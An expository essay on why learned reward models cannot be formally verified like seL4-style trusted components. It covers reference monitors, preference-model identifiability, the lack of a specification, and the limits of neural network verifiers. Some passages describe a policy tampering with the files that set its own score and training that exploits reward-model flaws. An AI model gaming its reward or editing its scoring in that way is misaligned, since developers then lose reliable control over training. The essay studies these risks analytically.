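# Why a learned reward model cannot be a verifiable trusted component

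## Trusted components in computer security and the reward model's place in training

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system during that system's training. Developers use one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, and because people cannot read and grade every output from a long training run. The training procedure uses the scores to adjust the system being trained, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. An error in the reward model can therefore cause recurring errors in the policy's outputs.

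In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the guarantee that the whole system offers. Since the 1970s, security engineers have tried to keep such components few and small, and to write a precise specification of what each should do. Someone can then verify the component by checking that it meets the specification on every input it might receive. Nobody knows how to verify a reward model in this sense.

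### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, "trusted" means only that other things depend on a component, whereas in ordinary speech it is a compliment. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to the early years of the field, when the trusted parts of a system were all those it had to rely on to stay secure. Components were called "trustworthy" if there was evidence that they would not fail. For example, a payment server is trusted as soon as a bank starts using it, even if no one has tested it, and becomes trustworthy when someone produces good reasons to believe it works.

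A system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all its trusted components. The phrase can mislead because, as Gollmann puts it, TCBs "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". On a desktop computer, the TCB includes the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware, but it need not include the word processor. If the kernel keeps programs apart properly, a broken word processor can ruin its own user's documents but cannot read anyone else's.

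### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, is the classic account of how to build a TCB. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. Anderson explained that the machines of the day could not allow this safely because the operating system's own code ran with memory protection off. Any part of the system could reach any data, so every part had to be correct. A typical operating system had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson's panel judged it virtually impossible to validate the design and the code.

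The panel's answer was to move the security decisions into one small mechanism. A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can certify a mechanism that an attacker can alter.
- It must always be invoked, and that includes requests from the operating system's own code.
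- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct.

Anderson equated the demand for smallness with a demand for provability. It had to be possible to prove logically that the mechanism was complete, correctly implemented and faithful to a model. The panel therefore asked for a formal definition of "secure" before anyone designed the kernel. Researchers soon supplied one in the Bell–LaPadula model, which lets a program read a file only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. A companion rule governs writing. A theorem shows that a system that starts in a secure state and follows the rules will remain secure.

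The Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Its four divisions run from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), and it grades both a system's security features and the evidence for its security. The Orange Book notes that confidence in a TCB becomes harder to reach as its code grows. It also notes that when security is added to an existing system, the TCB spreads over most of that system, which makes thorough analysis impractical and leaves test results as the best available evidence. No test of something so complex can be exhaustive, so a later attack might still succeed, and the Orange Book therefore places such systems in its lower classes. Class A1, the highest, requires a formal specification and a demonstration that the implementation is consistent with it.

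### What a verified component looks like

For a long time, projects that aimed for complete proof did not achieve it. A team at UCLA in the 1970s spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished about 20% of its proofs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed to be the first proof of full functional correctness for a general-purpose operating-system kernel. Their kernel, also called seL4, is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged part of the system and leaves device drivers and the rest outside. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

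The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one gives the result of each operation but not how the kernel achieves it. The scheduler, which decides what program runs next, takes only a few lines to describe this way. It either switches to any thread that is ready or sits idle. The second description adds the data structures and algorithms, such as the queues that hold threads of each priority, and the third is the C code itself. Klein and colleagues proved that the abstract description permits everything the C code can do. They placed no restriction on how user programs behave, so the result holds even when those programs are buggy or malicious. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

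This took about 200,000 lines of proof, or some 23 lines for each line of C, and a computer checked every step. The work took around 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest mostly spent on tools that later projects could reuse. Use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest. Verification found another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple slips, and some of those could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

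Even so, the proof has edges. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the research group behind the kernel, it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines at its completion in 2009. The boot code made up the remainder. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what a user must still take on trust:

- the hardware works as the formal model predicts;
- the handwritten assembly code, some 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches;
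- the boot code leaves the kernel in a proper initial state;
- devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave;
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, no information escapes through channels missing from the hardware model, such as the timing of operations.

In 2009 the list also included the compiler, but the team has since removed it for some processors by checking the compiled program itself. The remaining list is short enough for an engineer to examine each item. However, as Klein and colleagues concede, a proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want.

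The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of use. It has found defects in the boot code, in its assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in configurations without a proof. These are the developers' own figures, but they count in the proof's favour because the reported defects were outside what the proof covers.

Keeping a proof current also takes a lot of work. When the team added a new kind of reply message to the kernel, the change touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions in many other places. Re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

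### How a reward model gets its scores

Most reward models start as language models already trained to predict text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The resulting network takes a prompt and a response and computes one score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that, in the standard recipe, developers use only the network's output at the end of the response and discard the numbers it produces along the way.

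The network learns from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, though sometimes another language model does the marking. A formula by Bradley and Terry, published in 1952, links the scores to those choices. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

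Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. An optimizer then changes the network's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons. A surprising choice influences this update more than an expected one. In this example, the penalty changes with the gap at a rate of 0.73 if the annotator chose B and 0.27 if the annotator chose A.

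Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would have given the same probabilities, because only the gap enters the formula. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and there is no value above which an answer counts as correct. The formula also assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls this a useful approximation that often works well. No one states what makes an answer good, so the standard exists only in the annotators' choices, and the network has to extrapolate from those to every answer it later scores.

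For a prompted judge, developers give a general-purpose language model written instructions, such as a list of criteria for a good medical answer, along with the output to assess. The model writes a verdict, and a short program extracts a grade from the text. No one has to train the model on comparisons for the particular task, and people can read the criteria and change them. But how the model applies the criteria depends on billions of parameters, just as the score from a numerical reward model does. When the verdict serves as the reward, the judge therefore belongs in the same category as those reward models.

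The scores then drive the training of the policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the standard pipeline, which looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's response and $\pi_0$ is the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved away from those of the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets the price of moving. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, typically one called PPO, then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an average score of 2.0 at a divergence of 5 nats is worth 1.5. The optimizer would give up some of the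 score to stay closer to the starting model, but only at that rate.

In most reinforcement learning, the environment determines the reward, as the rules of chess determine who has won. Here a learned network supplies the reward instead. Nothing else in the training loop compares a response with what people wanted, so training makes wrong answers more common if they score well. This makes the reward model a trusted component. Developers have another safeguard, since they can test the policy after training and discard a bad one, but those tests cover only a sample of the behaviour that the reward model has influenced.

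### The reward model against Anderson's requirements

A reward model scores each response that the policy writes during training, much as a reference monitor checks a program's attempt to open a file. The monitor allows or denies the attempt, and the reward model returns a number, but in both cases the system uses the result to decide what to accept.

Engineers can largely protect a reward model from tampering. They can take the file that holds its weights (the learned parameters) and compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. They can then sign the hash and check the signature before each run. This protects the file from the moment of signing but doesn't show what happened before then. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no outsider can check the training by repeating it and comparing hashes, because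 details as small as the graphics driver version can alter the numerical results.

Two recent projects try to narrow that gap. *AIBoMGen* (2026) trains the model on a controlled platform that signs a record of the training, although the prototype supports only some simple kinds of model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes the trainer may be dishonest and lets a verifier who knows the starting state check hashes of the run with little computation. Its guarantee depends on the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of a particular virtual machine.

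Tampering can also come from the policy, which may be able to edit the files that determine its own score if it learns to operate a computer. *BenchShield* (2026) applies Anderson's approach to this problem in the evaluation of AI agents. It treats the agent and everything the agent can touch as hostile, and puts the scoring behind a small set of trusted components on the host machine. The same separation would work in training.

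For a reward model, the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked means that every reward in the training run must come from the intended network and must have been computed for the response it is attached to. When a company runs its own training loop, ordinary code can ensure this. When an outside provider supplies the scores, the provider might substitute a cheaper model or return an old result. *VRMaaS* (2026) attaches a cryptographic proof to each score, showing that the declared model produced it from the declared input. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can sign claims about what the chip has computed. This remains a proposal with open engineering problems. They also noted in April 2025 that the confidential computing then available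 on graphics processors did not yet support jobs that ran across several of them.

A kernel acting as a reference monitor checks every access for as long as the machine runs. In the standard pipeline, the reward model scores responses during training but is absent when the finished policy answers real users. No signature can change this, so the reward model can meet the "always invoked" requirement during training at most. The policy's behaviour on new prompts depends on how it generalises.

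With that reservation, existing and proposed tools can largely meet the requirements of tamper-proofing and constant invocation. They establish integrity, meaning that the intended network ran on the intended input and nobody altered the result, but not that the network's judgement was right. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer answers, whatever they contain, will still do so if its weights are signed, it runs on sealed hardware and every score comes with a proof. *VRMaaS* disclaims any proof that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned, and *BenchShield* acknowledges that it does not show that a scoring procedure fully captures what people intended.

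Anderson's remaining requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to prove correct, is the one that a reward model fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the range of sizes at 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Parameters and lines of code are different units, but the comparison with seL4 is still useful because a reward model's behaviour lies mainly in its parameters. The program that runs a neural network can be fairly short, and a patient team might verify it, but the proof would show only that the program multiplies the right matrices in the right order. Whether the answer about the sky deserved its 1.2 depends on the numbers in those matrices, and there is no specification to check them against. Klein and colleagues had an abstract specification for seL4, and their whole proof depends on it.

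Maintaining a proof would also be difficult. The small change to seL4 that took a person-year left more than 95% of the code unchanged. Retraining a reward model can change every parameter, so even if someone had a proof about the old network, there may be no unchanged part to which it still applies.

### Most trusted software is unverified too

One objection is that hardly any of the software people depend on has been formally verified. The kernels in phones and servers are far larger than seL4, and nobody has verified them as a whole, yet hospitals and banks run on them. The Orange Book uses the broad term "trusted computing base" partly to cover systems too large or complex to meet Anderson's demand for complete analysis. On this view, a reward model is one more large component that has to rest on testing, and judging it by seL4 applies a standard that almost no software meets.

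The objection is right that a component can be useful without a proof. The seL4 project reports that unverified configurations of its kernel have had some defects, but fewer than ordinary software. The presence of an adversary also does not distinguish a reward model from a large kernel, since attackers constantly search large kernels for flaws.

The first difference between a kernel and a reward model is that people can recognise a kernel's failures. If one user's program reads another user's files without permission, everyone agrees that this is a fault, even if nobody has written a full specification. Testers can therefore look for such faults and count them. When a reward model ranks one essay above another, two careful readers may disagree about whether it made a mistake.

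Repairing a reward model also differs from repairing a kernel. A programmer who learns of a flaw in a kernel can usually find and correct the lines responsible without changing the rest. Most of the bugs that the seL4 team found in its C code were typing errors, misread specifications and places that someone had forgotten to update. A reward model that overrates long answers has no corresponding line to correct. Developers can train it on further examples, but they then have to test it again for whatever else has changed.

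The largest difference is that the training procedure itself searches for flaws in the reward model. Attackers on a kernel are outsiders, and the maker can patch a hole once someone reports it. Each round of training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so if a response scores well because of a mistake in the reward model, similar responses become more likely, without malice on anyone's part. The responses also drift away from the kind on which developers tested the reward model, so its earlier test results become a weaker guide to its current performance.

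Someone with enough time and money could shrink a large unverified kernel, specify it and verify its core, and seL4 shows what that costs. More money would not be enough to verify a reward model, for four reasons. No specification states, independently of the network, which outputs deserve which scores. The network is far too large for the methods that can prove properties of neural networks. No one can read from its parameters why one answer scored higher than another. And its scores become less reliable as training optimizes the policy against them.

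## The missing specification

A proof of correctness relates a component to a specification, as the seL4 proof relates the kernel's C code to its abstract description. With a reward model the component is to hand, since the network's weights fix its score for every prompt and response. The specification would have to settle, for any prompt $x$ and any two responses $y$ and $y'$, which response is better. An engineer who had such a relation could state correctness in one line:

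$$y \text{ is better than } y' \text{ as a reply to } x \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y) > r(x,y').$$

The right-hand side is arithmetic, but nobody has a formal definition of the left-hand side for most of what people ask an AI system to do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) shows how hard it is to formalise even a simpler requirement, that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the definition would need a detailed model of the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also dispute whether anyone was harmed in borderline cases. Defining "better" involves all of these difficulties and also requires ranking answers that harm nobody.

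### Preference labels are samples

The only standard for a reward model is the annotators' choices, which cannot replace a specification. A network could match every label in a set of 100,000 comparisons and still rank other responses badly. Comparing its scores with the labels therefore tests the network but cannot verify it, however many labels there are.

The labels also conflict with each other. The people who labelled comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, published in 2022, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two annotators picked at random would agree that often if 84% of annotators favoured the same response on every pair, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. In real data the split will vary, because some pairs are easy and others are contested.

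Annotators disagree partly out of carelessness and partly because they want different things. The Bradley–Terry formula treats all of this disagreement as noise around a single hidden strength for each answer. If half the annotators firmly prefer a short answer and half firmly prefer a long one, the best fit gives both answers the same strength, which would normally mean that they are equally good, even though no annotator thinks so.

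A majority vote would at least produce a verdict on every pair. But polling a hundred people only collects more samples, and no prover can be used to deduce what those people would choose on a pair they have never seen.

### What perfect data would leave open

Even if there were unlimited annotators who behaved exactly as the formula assumes, their choices would not determine a single reward function. For example, we can add a second prompt, which asks how to remove a wine stain, to the earlier one about the sky, whose two answers had scores of 1.2 and 0.2.

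| Response | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, answer A | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Sky, answer B | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Stain, answer C | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Stain, answer D | 0.4 | −2.6 |

Network 2 adds 10 to each of Network 1's scores for the sky prompt and subtracts 3 from each of its scores for the stain prompt. Both networks predict that people prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and C to D with probability 0.62. In general, adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to the scores $r(x,y)$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt and $c(x)$ cancels. Yet Network 1 ranks C above B, while Network 2 ranks B far above C.

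Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of this freedom remains with different kinds of data, even in infinite quantity. In their more general setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. Annotators compare complete runs that begin in different states, which leaves one constant undetermined across all starting states, whereas comparisons within a single prompt leave a separate constant for each prompt. Reward can also shift between steps in ways that change every run's total by the same amount, and the data don't constrain the reward for steps the agent could never reach.

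Much of this ambiguity is harmless. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the training objective whatever the policy does, and both networks in the table would train the same policy. An engineer could also write a specification about the gaps between scores for the same prompt, which don't depend on $c(x)$. The ambiguity matters if a developer uses the absolute scores. For example, a rule that discards every response below zero would keep all four answers under Network 1 but discard both stain answers under Network 2.

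The result also depends heavily on how people err. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, we can infer the size of the gap between two scores from how often annotators choose the lower-scored option. Annotators who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the scores and not their scale, so noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. Scale affects training because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\alpha$, the weight of the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting model. Skalse and colleagues caution that real people are unlikely to match the assumed noise exactly.

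Ambiguity in the reward becomes more serious when the environment changes. Suppose an agent issues a command that succeeds half the time in training. One reward function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 0 for success and 1 for failure. Both give the command an expected reward of 0.5. Expert demonstrations reflect only expected rewards, so they cannot distinguish the two functions. On a new machine where the command always succeeds, the first function gives it 1 and the second gives it 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits such data perfectly can assign any expected reward. Comparisons of complete runs avoid this problem because the annotator sees how each run turned out, but they still do not constrain the reward for any step that was impossible in the training environment.

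### Written criteria need a reader

Developers can also write the standard down, either as a constitution, which sets out general principles for an AI system's behaviour, or as a rubric, which lists criteria for one kind of task. Their advantage over preference labels alone is that they exist independently of the network, so a person can argue that a judge misapplied them.

But a prover cannot start from an English sentence. A rubric for medical answers might include the item "advises urgent care if the symptoms warrant it". Nearly all the difficulty is in the word "warrant". Developers can split the item into smaller ones, such as whether the answer mentions chest pain or includes an emergency number, and an ordinary program can check some of those. They give the part that needs judgement to a language model. Two language models with the same rubric can return different verdicts, and the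 rubric has no formal meaning that would settle which is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). A pool of human judges who rely on intuition is at level 1. A natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2, so moving from preference labels to a rubric moves up one level. Formal language first appears at level 3, for limited properties that people can write by hand.

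A second learned model could serve as the specification for the first. A proof that the two networks agree to within 0.1 on every input would be a real theorem, but it would be evidence of quality only if the second network were right. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which argues for reward models, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that a proof against a learned specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate. They add that a model trained to be easy to verify against a learned specification may come to exploit loopholes in that specification.

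### The regress argument

These failures have a common cause. Verifying a reward model completely requires a complete formal specification of which responses are better. If developers had one that a computer could evaluate, they could use it directly as the reward and would have no reason to train a network to imitate it. They therefore use reward models where no such specification is available. Leike and colleagues justify the method in much the same way, arguing that some of what users intend may have no simple, crisp formalisation and may have to be learned.

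As it stands, the argument assumes that developers could train on a specification whenever one exists, which is not always true. Theorem proving has an exact definition of a valid proof, but a weak policy may fail on every attempt, and if every attempt scores zero, the scores give the optimizer no information about how to improve the policy. Developers might then train a network to give partial credit. An exact check can also be too slow, as when each engineering design needs a week of simulation. Some exact specifications cannot be evaluated in every case by any procedure, such as the requirement that a program never perform a certain action however long it runs.

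The conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Developers use reward models where they have no complete specification that is also fast and informative enough to train on. In theorem proving or engineering design, they can run the exact check on a sample of outputs and count how often the reward model favoured one that fails. Even there, the specification covers only the finished product. It defines a valid proof but not how much credit a partial proof deserves, which is what the reward model estimates. For advice, summaries, essays and most conversation, no exact check exists, even a slow one, so the original argument holds.

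### Partial specifications

A specification doesn't have to be complete to be worth proving. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for randomized testing, distinguishes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* between a specification, which describes what a system does, and a property, which is something that should always or never be true. People can write down some properties of a good reward model. One is that the score should not change when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning:

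$$|r(x, y) - r(x, t(y))| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x, y \text{ and every rewording } t \text{ in a set } T.$$

The set $T$ is hard to define formally because "without changing its meaning" is itself informal. Replacing "fast" with "quick" preserves the meaning of "a fast car" but not of "fast asleep". An engineer would have to settle for a fixed list of edits, such as changing the spacing or replacing "don't" with "do not", and would prove the property only for those edits.

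The regress argument doesn't apply to this property. The property limits the difference between two scores without specifying what either should be, so nobody could train a policy on it alone, and it can be stated even where no full specification exists. A proof would guarantee that no single edit on the list can gain the policy more than $\varepsilon$, even in responses unlike any the developers tested. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the guarantee weakens as edits accumulate, since ten in a row could move the score by $10\varepsilon$.

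However, a network that gives every response a score of zero satisfies the property. A network that rewards length regardless of content might also satisfy it, since the listed edits barely change the length. Adding more invariances of the same kind would rule out more ways of cheating, but the constant network would satisfy all of them.

In some areas, one can state more substantive properties. For questions about sums, one could require that an answer with the right total score higher than the same answer with a wrong total. The constant network fails this requirement. But a calculator could check the total, so the regress argument applies again on a small scale. The properties that best specify quality tend to be available where an ordinary program could already judge it.

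Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two other ways to make a partial specification useful. One is to write a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it is easy to state but rejects some harmless behaviour. The other is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the difficult component. No one can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can define a collision and try to prove that the car avoids one. For a language-model agent, the equivalent might be a proof that it cannot open a network connection outside an approved list. Because this guarantee doesn't depend on the reward model, it holds whatever effect the reward model had on training, but it also doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are good.

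### Proposals to write specifications for AI

Some researchers want to rely much more on proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. An AI could discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, while people would control the proof checker and, with AI assistance, the specification. The checker can be tiny, and one they cite has about 300 lines of Python.

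Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme does not try to verify a reward model or any other large network. They expect that most deployed systems of this kind will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They also regard writing the code and the proof as the hard steps at present, and many of their early targets have short specifications, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. A reward model's code already exists, but nobody can write its specification.

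Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They consider learning the specification from human data, which is how reward models are trained, and conclude that much work remains before this is a reliable way to obtain one. Their reasons include the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues analysed and the difficulty of interpreting the learned network.

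Their safety specifications also serve a different purpose from a reward model. A system must be able to satisfy them completely, so that there is no further pressure to optimize. A reward model has no such stopping point, because a higher score always counts as better. Even if people could specify which answers are unacceptable, developers would still need something to rank the acceptable ones.

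Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the criticism that their approach is impractical by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and so face the same difficulty. They also expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, provide some evidence of how much AI could help in late 2025. They asked six language models to write formal specifications for 164 short programming exercises. One exercise is to sort every third element of a list and leave the rest unchanged. A correct specification must require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Without that clause, a program could turn 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2 into 0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 and pass, because the three zeros are in order.

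Yang and colleagues checked each specification by trying to prove that it accepted correct input–output pairs, about 756 per exercise on average, and then looking for proofs that it also accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model produced 46 specifications that passed both checks, or 28%, and the worst produced two. These figures understate the models' skill at writing specifications, because a correct one fails if the AI prover cannot complete the proofs. Even with specifications written by human experts, the best prover completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164. Newer models may well do better, but each exercise had a known right answer and a reference program, and nobody can supply nearly that much for a specification of a good essay.

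Experts also get specifications wrong. Heiser (2009), in *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, reports that the seL4 team found about 150 bugs in its specification, roughly as many as in the C code. The proof work helped find them, because a proof attempt fails when code and specification disagree, and the engineers then have to decide which one is wrong. They could decide because they largely knew what a kernel ought to do. A first attempt to specify human values is likely to contain mistakes too, but a faulty specification can still be useful if it is precise enough for people to find the faults.

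Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, recommends being "extremely skeptical" that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, and Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Omohundro replied in a comment that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce and could help people find errors in a specification, but it would not resolve disagreements between annotators about what they want from an answer.

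Funding has moved towards software that people already know how to specify. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 proposal appeared, runs a programme on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* says the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to formal tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for production software and hardware, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

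### The finite-rulebook theorem

A recent impossibility theorem might seem to show that the search for a complete specification was hopeless from the start. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
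- The rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour, for example whether it ever performs a forbidden operation.
- Every entry in a rulebook comes with finite evidence that a machine can check.

Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, can be both correct and complete for the three requirements that Pérez-Acle studies. A program must never perform the forbidden operation, must never let its output depend on a secret, and must always answer eventually. A record of a run can prove that a program performed the forbidden operation, but no finite record can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture,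 open since 1742.

The theorem does not apply to a reward model that scores ordinary text. Such a model reads a response of limited length and performs a limited amount of computation, so the possible cases are finite, although there are far too many to check one by one. The theorem also assumes that someone has already written a fixed specification, which a reward model lacks.

It does apply to reward models in one situation, when the policy writes programs and the reward model judges from the code whether they are safe. If each program is limited to $T$ steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take close to $T$ steps on some program, so a reward model that answers much faster must err or abstain on at least one program. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on its own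 code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts.

That program has to contain a copy of the checker. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the program would be about 14 gigabytes long, and a policy is unlikely to write it. The same limit applies to any fast checker, including a short one written by hand. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. Much shorter programs may well fool a reward model, but they would do so because of what it learned from its training data, which this theorem doesn't cover.

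## Size and the reach of neural network verifiers

Suppose a developer has specified a property of a reward model, such as the earlier requirement that no edit on a fixed list may move the score by more than $\varepsilon$. The developer can check this for one response and 1,000 edits by running the network 1,001 times. But the property covers every response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens. A proof therefore has to deal with whole sets of inputs at once.

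A neural network verifier is a program that takes a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries either to prove that the property holds for the whole set or to find an input that breaks it. Published results fall far short of verifying a full-sized reward model, partly because of the model's size and partly because of its inputs.

### Bounding a network's output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Many networks use neurons that apply the function relu, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. A tiny network of this kind computes

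$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for $f(x)$. The true range is 0 to 1, because $f(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$. Interval propagation overestimates the range because it bounds the two terms separately, which allows both to be 1 at once, although they depend on the same $x$ and one of them is always zero.

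The interval bound cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though this is true, so the verifier has to return "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes methods like this as sound but incomplete, meaning they never prove a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

Branch-and-bound deals with the "unknown" cases by splitting the problem. In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of $x$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is zero, and when $x$ is between −1 and 0, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is zero. In both cases the total lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the verifier has recovered the true range and proved the property.

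A better bound can make the split unnecessary. A method called CROWN bounds each neuron with a straight line and expresses the final bound in terms of the original input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When CROWN adds the two lines, $x$ cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1.

Loose bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided networks between two graphics processors in a way that forced them to use interval bounds for some inner neurons, then compared the results with CROWN's usual bounds. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the difference was negligible. The lower bounds differed by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six. A language model with 8 billion parameters typically has more than 30 layers, each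 more complicated than these.

### Why the splits multiply

Suppose a network adds ten copies of the absolute-value example, each with its own input. The true maximum is 10, but interval propagation gives 20. Splitting on the sign of one input lowers the bound to 19 in each half, so a verifier that relies on intervals must split on all ten inputs to prove that the total never exceeds 10. That makes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, cases. CROWN would prove this property without splitting, but on harder networks its bounds are loose too, and each relu neuron that could be on or off may then double the number of cases.

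No known method avoids this growth on every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues showed that verifying relu networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, by running the network once, but no one knows a method that always finds one quickly. The search may take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

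The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a formula whose variables can be true or false, and the network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Some neurons compute whether the formula holds, and others detect any input that is neither 0 nor 1. The network can then produce a particular output only if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

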